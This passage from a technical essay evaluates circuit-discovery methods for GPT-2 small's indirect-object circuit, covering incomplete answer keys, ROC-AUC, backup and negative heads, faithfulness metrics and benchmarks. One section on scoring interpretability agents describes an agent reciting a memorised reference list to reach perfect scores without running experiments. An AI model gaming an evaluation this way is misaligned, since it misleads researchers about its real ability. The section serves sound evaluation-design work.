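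Researchers could narrow the range by testing a random sample of the unlisted findings individually. If measured precision is 70% and experiments confirm 40% of the sampled findings, the estimate of true precision is

70% + 30% × 40% = 82%.

This estimate is only as good as the sample and the test.

The list may also contain heads that do not belong there. Let f be the number of findings that are on the list but not real. True precision is then (t − f + u)/n and the gap becomes (u − f)/n, so measured precision is too high when f is larger than u. The two irrelevant heads in the Python circuit would have counted toward f if Conmy and colleagues had kept them in the reference and a method had returned them.

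Recall changes less predictably, because completing the list makes the denominator larger. If the three extra heads are the only real ones missing, the complete list has 29 heads. A's recall then drops from 54% to 48% because it missed all three, while B's rises from 77% to 79% because it found them.

These errors matter most when comparing methods. If every method lost the same amount of precision to unlisted heads, their ranking would not change. But a method designed to find backups will usually return more real but unlisted heads than one that measures only the intact model, so it loses more precision, even though it could help to correct the omissions.

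### The effect on ROC-AUC

Real heads missing from the list also affect ROC-AUC, which compares a random listed head with a random unlisted one. Suppose a fraction α of the unlisted heads are real. For a simple case, suppose also that the method ranks these hidden heads just like the listed ones. The randomly chosen unlisted head is then one of two things:

- With probability 1 − α, it is irrelevant. The listed head ranks above it with a probability equal to the method's true AUC.
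- With probability α, it is a hidden real head. The two heads come from the same distribution of ranks, so each is equally likely to be on top.

Adding the two cases gives

measured AUC = (1 − α) × true AUC + α/2.

The published list leaves 118 of the model's 144 heads unlisted. If ten of them are real, α is 10/118, or about 0.085. A method with a true AUC of 0.95 then has a measured AUC of

0.915 × 0.95 + 0.042 = 0.912.

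A perfect ranking would score only 0.958, and a method with a true AUC of 0.80 would score 0.775. The hidden heads pull every score towards 0.5, but as long as the assumption holds, a better method still scores higher than a worse one.

Leaving a few real backup heads out of the reference has little effect on the score. If 11.1 and 11.6 are the only real backups among the 133 heads that Gong and colleagues counted as incorrect, a perfect ranking could still score 0.992, and CoAx's score of 0.941 would need only a small correction.

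The distortion is also smaller when researchers score connections. The reference has about 40 connections for each listed head, so ten hidden heads would account for roughly 400 of the 31,882 unlisted connections, or a little over 1%. A perfect ranking could then score about 0.994. But a method that returned all 1,041 listed connections and those 400 would have a measured precision of only 72%, even if every connection was real.

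Backups break the assumption behind the formula, because an intact-state score tends to rank them with the irrelevant heads instead of the listed ones. The formula therefore needs a second quantity, h, for the chance that a listed head ranks above a hidden one:

measured AUC = (1 − α) × AUC against irrelevant heads + α × h.

This example compares two methods, again with ten hidden heads among the 118. The intact-state method ranks listed heads above irrelevant ones 90% of the time and ranks hidden heads no differently from irrelevant ones, so h is also 0.90. The other method ranks listed heads above irrelevant ones 92% of the time and ranks hidden heads no differently from listed ones, so h is 0.50.

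| Method | AUC against irrelevant heads | h | Measured AUC | AUC with the hidden heads counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the intact model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.789 |
| Removes the name movers first | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.884 | 0.920 |

The intact-state method has a slightly higher measured score, although the other method separates the listed heads from irrelevant ones better and also finds the hidden heads. The last column averages over the 26 listed heads and the ten hidden ones. For the intact-state method, the average is (26 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.50)/36, where the 0.50 is used because the method ranks a hidden head above an irrelevant one only half the time.

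This example assumes ten hidden heads, but nobody knows the true number. It shows that a small difference in ROC-AUC between an intact-state method and one built to find backups is not enough to show which is better. A large difference is safer evidence, because even with ten hidden heads, the unlisted part of the formula has less than a tenth of the weight.

### Does an idle backup belong to the circuit?

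The calculations so far count an unlisted backup head as a correct finding, but whether that is right depends on what the researcher wants the circuit to explain.

There is a good case for leaving out the backup heads if the question is which heads produce "Mary" when the model runs normally. One of the two questions Conmy and colleagues asked was whether a method avoids components that do not take part in the behaviour. A head that contributes nothing until an experimenter disables three others does not take part in any ordinary sense. On this view, such a head is a false positive, and the published list of 26 heads is too long rather than too short.

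The same view gives no reason to leave out the negative heads, which are active in the intact model. A list of normally active heads would have about 18 members: the 16 core heads and the two negative heads. Against that list, method A has 100% precision and 78% recall, while method B has 80% precision and 89% recall. None of the four papers in the table specifies a key like this. The key in CircuitKIT instead includes some of the backup heads and, judging by its named classes, no negative heads.

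It is also hard to define "normally active" so that it excludes the backups but keeps the name movers. Removing either group from the intact model does about the same damage, so a rule based on that damage would exclude both groups or neither. A rule based on direct contributions separates them better, but the backups still contribute something, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off.

A circuit meant to predict what happens when someone changes the model should include the backup heads. Suppose an engineer wants to stop GPT-2 small from copying names and removes heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, because a circuit of normally active heads lists them as the ones that copy them. The model will still prefer "Mary". The engineer needed a list of the heads that would take over, so a method that found those heads should get credit.

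Researchers can avoid choosing between these questions by reporting recall separately for each class. Method B found 14 of the 16 core heads, four of the eight backup heads and both negative heads. A reader interested only in normal operation can ignore the backup heads, while a reader planning to edit the model can see that Method B missed half of them. Separating the classes does not help with precision, because an unlisted head belongs to no class until someone tests it.

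### Reasons to keep the answer key

An unlisted head may be a false positive, like the heads that Conmy and colleagues treated as extraneous. If researchers excused every unlisted head as a possible discovery, a method that returned all 144 heads would have perfect precision. It is reasonable to count an unlisted head as an error until an experiment shows that the head matters.

A mismatch is also easy to explain away after seeing it. Zheng and colleagues compared their method with a published circuit for completing acronyms and recovered four of its eight heads. Their method also assigned different functions to heads 8.11 and 10.10, although earlier work had found that both heads could play the same two roles. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the heads having more than one function. They may be right, but because they also cite agreement with the published circuit as evidence that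 their method works, disagreement has to count against it, at least until someone tests their explanation.

Researchers know the exact circuits of transformers built with Tracr. On two of these, ACDC recovered every connection and reached a ROC-AUC of 1 when it replaced activations with zeros. When it used activations from other inputs, it scored 0.679 on one and 0.200 on the other. Errors in the reference circuits can't explain these low scores. But the components of most Tracr transformers barely interact, so they are of little use for testing whether a method finds backups.

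The strongest practical argument for a shared reference circuit is that it lets researchers compare methods. Within a single experiment, the reference has the same omissions for every method, so they do not change the methods' ranking if the methods treat the missing heads alike. Such comparisons have been useful, for example in showing how much ACDC depends on whether it replaces activations with zeros or with activations from other sentences.

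Results from different papers are still not comparable, even when the papers use the same reference circuit. In its own paper, IBCircuit recovered the published heads better than attribution patching, subnetwork probing and ACDC. In the comparison by Seth and colleagues, it found five of the 15 heads, while edge attribution patching found nine. Zheng and colleagues report that mask-learning methods, a group that includes IBCircuit, recovered much less of the circuit than activation patching, which replaces one component's activation at a time.

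These results do not necessarily contradict each other. One paper ranked only heads, another included MLP layers and the third included MLP neurons. They also used different measures and possibly different lists of correct heads. Their combined results therefore don't show whether IBCircuit is good at recovering the circuit for this task. To find out, researchers would have to publish the exact list of correct components, the set of candidates and the rule for choosing the cutoff, and others would have to use the same ones.

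### Scoring interpretability agents

Researchers can use the same answer keys to grade interpretability agents, which are language models that plan and run experiments on other models. Zheng and colleagues cite *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay and colleagues, 2026) for the point that circuits with different structures can be functionally equivalent. An agent might therefore find a circuit that works as well as the published one but shares few of its heads, and a score based on overlap would count most of the heads it found as errors.

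Unlike ACDC, an agent may reproduce the reference list from its training data. Wang and colleagues published the list in 2022 and many later papers repeat it, so recent training data probably includes it. An agent that recites the 26 heads without running an experiment gets 100% precision and recall, while one that finds the same heads by experiment and adds 11.1 and 11.6 gets 93% precision, even if both extra heads are real backups.

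Reordering the heads within each layer can make memorized head numbers less useful, since it changes the numbers but not what the model computes. After a random reordering, an agent that recited the published list would match about seven of the 26 heads on average, for a precision of 28%. This is higher than the 18% expected from guessing because the list still gives the number of heads in each layer. For example, six are in layer 10, so the agent would still make six guesses there.

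Even after reordering, an agent could recall that the name movers are in layers 9 and 10 and attend from "to" to the indirect object, then look for heads that do this. That would take at least some real experiments, but they would only confirm a known account of the mechanism, so a high score would still be weak evidence that the agent could work out a circuit nobody has described. Testing that ability requires a task whose circuit is not in the agent's training data, such as one that researchers have traced but not published. The answer key for that task could be as incomplete as the old one.

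## Scoring a discovered circuit by what it does

A researcher can also test a discovered circuit for faithfulness, as Wang and colleagues did with theirs. This test doesn't use the published list of heads, so omissions from the list cannot distort the result. But it can also miss backup heads, and it sometimes gives a circuit a higher score for leaving out negative heads.

### High overlap, zero faithfulness

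Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared overlap with faithfulness in GPT-2 small. They corrupted each sentence by replacing the second "John" with a third name, which leaves the model with almost no preference between "Mary" and "John". Everything outside the circuit takes its values from the corrupted sentence, and the score is

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted model) ÷ (intact model − corrupted model),

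where each term is a logit difference. The intact model's was 3.80 and the corrupted model's was 0.03, so a circuit with a logit difference of 3.20 would score 0.84.

The researchers ranked connections with edge attribution patching and took the smallest circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-traced circuit. This circuit would score very well on recall against the hand-traced one, but its faithfulness was 0%. A circuit chosen the same way for the year-range task was 51% faithful.

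Overlap counts a head as found even if the circuit lacks the connections that supply that head with information. On the subject-verb agreement task, Hanna and colleagues traced a similar failure largely to one missing connection, from the input to the first layer's MLP. The same connection may be missing here, since GPT-2 small favours the wrong name without that MLP.

A backup head improves a circuit's faithfulness only when the circuit lacks the head it backs up. In the toy model of a backup, the backup adds 0.9 if the circuit lacks the primary path and nothing otherwise. This is why the 13-head circuit could match the model more closely than the 26-head circuit despite having no backups.

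Leaving negative heads out of a circuit changes its score, because the circuit then tends to prefer "Mary" too strongly. This counts against the circuit only if the researcher treats a score of 1.2 as worse than 1. Hanna and colleagues think negative heads belong in the circuit, and they select connections by the absolute size of their effect to include them. They also suspected that one of their circuits for another task scored well partly because it lacked negative heads. They point out that many circuits can reach the same faithfulness, but a circuit that is also complete should be nearly unique.

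### How far the published circuit's score moves

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit depends on how they ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit the same and changed the details:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Higher |
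| Use values from single sentences instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the word positions at which the circuit includes each head | Lower |
| Average over more replacement sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that mention "John" first | Higher than with "Mary" first |
| Average the percentages for individual sentences | Higher |

The last change can alter the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which hides this kind of mismatch. In the tests by Miller and colleagues, the percentages for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

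Ablating connections at the listed word positions most closely matches the 2022 diagram. This gave a median score well over 100%, so the connections missing from the diagram must, on balance, weaken the model's preference for "Mary". Some of them may feed the negative heads, but the experiment doesn't separate connections by class of head.

Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the same level at which it is described, but they do not think one type of ablation is always right. Zero ablation also destroys whatever makes the model predict that a name comes next, so the circuit has to include that mechanism. Mean ablation leaves the mechanism in place and tests only how the model chooses between the names.

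The same problem arises even when researchers know the circuit exactly. ACDC scored badly on two transformers built with Tracr when it replaced activations with those from other inputs. One of these transformers calculates what proportion of the previous characters are "x", and its reference circuit included a connection that carries only information about position. Zeroing that connection breaks the calculation, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the connections needed under the second kind of ablation as the reference, and applied all methods to connections, ACDC and the two methods they compared it with recovered both circuits perfectly. ACDC's low scores therefore came from a reference that didn't fit the ablation, even though it described the program correctly.

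### Do built-in circuits contain backups?

Tracr transformers are also unlike ordinary models because most of their weights are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to implement circuits chosen in advance. Of their 86 models, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified circuit for the indirect-object task.

Besides getting the answer right, each network has to satisfy two conditions during training:

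- When the researchers replace the activations of a part of the circuit with those from another input, the output has to change as the planned circuit predicts.
- When they replace the activations of a part outside the circuit, the output has to stay correct. They call the penalty for breaking this rule the strictness loss.

The simplified indirect-object circuit has duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover parts, but no backup or negative name movers. The training discourages these from forming, because a backup that took over from the name mover would prevent the planned change in output, and a negative head outside the circuit would usually change the output when replaced.

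Two heads in the same layer could still duplicate or oppose each other without breaking either rule, because each part of this circuit occupies a whole layer of four heads. But the reference doesn't label such heads as backups or negative heads, so a method would get no credit for telling them apart.

These models are still useful for other comparisons. On 16 of the Tracr-based models, ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing on components, although the two had performed about equally in earlier tests on hand-traced circuits. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly, perhaps because the training left the gradients very small. If so, its low score is partly due to how Gupta and colleagues trained the models.

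A test for backups would need a planned circuit that includes one. Such a circuit could have a name mover, a second head that copies the name when the name mover's signal is missing, and a head that suppresses the copied name. The two-head OR gates that Chen and colleagues built come closest to this, but they perform no language task.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combined both approaches. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores circuits by faithfulness in GPT-2 small and three larger language models, and by ROC-AUC in one model with a built-in indirect-object circuit. To avoid judging a method by a single circuit, they measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot it against size. They then calculate two scores:

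- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better.

A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9 at nearly every size has a CPR of about 0.9 and a CMD of about 0.1. If another method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.3 at those sizes because they lack negative heads, its CPR is about 1.3 and its CMD about 0.3. The second method therefore scores better on CPR but worse on CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, suggests using CMD when the goal is to explain the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

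But finding negative heads may do little to improve a method's CMD. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model's logit difference was 3.56, and the 26-head circuit fell short of it by 0.46. Without its two negative heads, the circuit reached 4.07, overshooting by 0.51. The two figures may come from different runs, but on this evidence the circuit was almost as close to the model without the negative heads as with them. Leaving out negative heads increases the distance only if the rest of the circuit overshoots by more than the full circuit falls short. Including backup heads improves either score as little as it improves faithfulness at a single size, and their connections use up part of the size allowance.

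The benchmark's two kinds of test rank methods differently on the indirect-object task:

| Method | CMD in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | ROC-AUC on the built-in circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Activation patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching, values from another sentence | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Edge attribution patching, average values | 0.29 | 0.78 |
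| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Activation patching was the best method in GPT-2 small but did worse than random on the built-in circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They also note that it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing several together. Since the table includes only one built-in circuit, it is stronger evidence that the two scores measure different things than it is that activation patching is bad at finding circuits.

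CMD scores also depend little on how well a method does with small circuits. The area is measured with circuit size on a linear scale, so circuits with up to 1% of the connections determine only about 1% of the score. A method that recovered nothing with up to 2% of the connections and matched the model perfectly from 5% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.03, as good as most methods in the table. The reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues derived from the published one contains only about 3% of the connections. To judge circuits of that size, a reader needs the faithfulness at each size as well as the area.

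*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still uses the benchmark and reports that RelP, another attribution method, has the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two. This is evidence that RelP's circuits behave like the model, but CMD doesn't show which substitutes those circuits leave out.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains how a model behaves should also make the model's mistakes. On this task, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of the 100,000 test sentences in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. An average logit difference hardly registers so few cases, so the paper reports how often a circuit agrees with the model on sentences the model gets right and, separately, on those it gets wrong. These are the results with mean ablation:

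| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Integrated gradients, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The published circuit comes within 5% of the model's average preference but corrects about 85% of the model's mistakes. The two circuits that overshoot that preference the most reproduce the fewest errors, which is expected if they prefer "Mary" too strongly. Even the integrated-gradient circuit, which contains about a fifth of the model's connections, fails to reproduce more than half of the errors.

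One objection is that the model makes most of its errors when it gives competing answers nearly equal scores, so a small difference in the circuit can change the answer. The researchers therefore compared errors with correct answers for which the scores were equally close. This narrowed some of the gaps on other tasks, but every circuit tested on the indirect-object task still reproduced correct answers better than errors.

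A less accurate circuit can also reproduce more of the model's errors simply because it makes more errors, so agreement on errors has to be interpreted alongside agreement on correct answers. When the researchers replaced activations with values from single sentences instead of averages, the published circuit's agreement on errors rose to 40.6%, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%.

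They then searched for heads that would bring back the model's errors when restored. Adding 63 combinations of head and word position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of a similar kind reached a median of 29.3%, so about a quarter of the improvement could come from adding any heads. The rest is strong evidence that the published circuit lacks heads that, unlike the backup heads, affect the answer in the intact model.

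Some of the errors depended on the object in the sentence. The researchers took the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced and replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the right answer in 107 cases. In 68 of these, the correction disappeared when the S-inhibition heads were kept from responding to the change, so the object was affecting how strongly the model shifted attention away from "John". This effect may be related to the failures with kisses and necklaces that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found.

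Negative heads contributed to other errors. Five heads in the first layer changed how the model represented "Mary", so the name movers attended to that name less and the negative name movers attended to it more. Copying only this change into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. A circuit without negative heads would lack part of this mechanism, so including them can improve a circuit's score on the error test but not its CPR. Removing heads 10.7 and 11.10 from the larger circuit and recounting the reproduced errors would test this more directly.

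The error-reproduction test reveals little about backup heads because the primary name movers work normally throughout. A circuit could reproduce every error and still wrongly predict the effect of removing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* treats error reproduction as necessary but not sufficient for validating an explanation.

### When different circuits do the same thing

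Two discovery runs can return different connections even when they have found the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task, where a model that has seen "A B C D" and later "A B C" must predict "D". For each of five conditions (common tokens, rare tokens, two groups of intermediate frequency, and a mixture), they ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

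Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one group of tokens also improved performance on the others, and a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models. Repeated runs on the same group also returned different connections. These results are evidence against specialization, although some differences between the circuits suggested it, such as the systematically larger circuits for rare tokens. In small transformers trained to follow two different rules, the same procedure detected a difference, so it can find separate mechanisms when they exist. But it could miss advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model.

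The level of detail in a test also affects a circuit's score. If a circuit contains one connection from a head, many tests keep all of that head's outgoing connections. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections ACDC had selected. A method can therefore appear to have found a working circuit when much of the performance comes from connections it excluded.

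The researchers attribute the variety of circuits partly to redundancy, because small differences in the input can decide which of several equivalent routes a pruning algorithm keeps. This fits the OR-gate experiments and is another reason not to treat low overlap as proof of failure. But the experiments did not cover the indirect-object task, and the circuits are interchangeable only on the tests the researchers ran. Two circuits that each contain a different backup head could score the same in the intact model but lead to different predictions about the effect of removing one of those heads.

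To find stable structure, Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This is sensible for finding a core but bad for finding backups, because if four interchangeable connections each appear in a quarter of the runs, a majority rule discards all four. A separate list of connections that appear in only some runs would preserve them as candidates for further tests.

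### A reporting scheme

No single score covers normal operation, suppression and backup, so several have to appear together. Seth and colleagues built six diagnostics into CircuitKIT because one faithfulness figure depends so much on the ablation. None of the papers discussed here proposes the following scheme, which is a synthesis of their results:

1. State the reference list, the candidates, the cut-off, the type of ablation and whether the test removes heads or connections.
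2. Report how many of the 16 core heads, eight backups and two negative heads the method found, as three separate counts.
3. Ablate each unlisted head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three primary name movers. Record the change in the logit difference, with its sign, and the head's direct contribution in both states.
4. Report the whole circuit's faithfulness without hiding scores above 1, its agreement with the model on right and wrong answers, and its incompleteness score when the primary name movers are missing.

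The two ablations in step 3 give each unlisted head a provisional label:

| Logit difference when the head is ablated alone | When it is ablated after the primary name movers | Provisional label |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls by a similar amount | Active head missing from the core list |
| Hardly changes | Falls | Possible backup |
| Rises | Rises less, or falls | Possible negative head |
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | False positive until other evidence appears |

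Measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues show where these labels would be wrong. Head 10.2 fits the pattern for a backup. But head 11.2, a listed backup, and head 10.7, a negative name mover, both went from hurting the right answer to helping it. To tell them apart, a researcher also has to check whether each head raises or lowers the score of the name it attends to. The effects of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 hardly changed, so the table would miss these three listed backups. This is why step 3 includes direct contributions, and why a head that fails both ablations is only provisionally a false positive. Backups that can replace each other may also fail when tested individually, so the unlisted heads are worth ablating as a group.

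Testing heads takes little extra computation. Ten unlisted heads need 21 ablated runs over the test sentences, far fewer than CoAx needs to rank every head. If a method returned 1,594 unlisted connections, testing them all would take more than 3,000 runs, so a researcher would probably test a random sample. The error test needs about 11,000 sentences to collect 100 mistakes at the error rate in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*.

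Separate counts are also less precise than a combined score. With two negative heads, recall for that class can only be 0, 50% or 100%, and finding one more or one fewer backup head changes recall for backup heads by 12.5 percentage points. Reporting more figures gives researchers more chances to emphasize the flattering ones, so they should choose the thresholds and the main comparison before running the method.

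The scheme is hardest to apply to a new task, where nobody has yet identified the primary heads or classified the others. A researcher could still report faithfulness and error agreement, but the second ablation, like CoAx, requires knowing the primary heads first.
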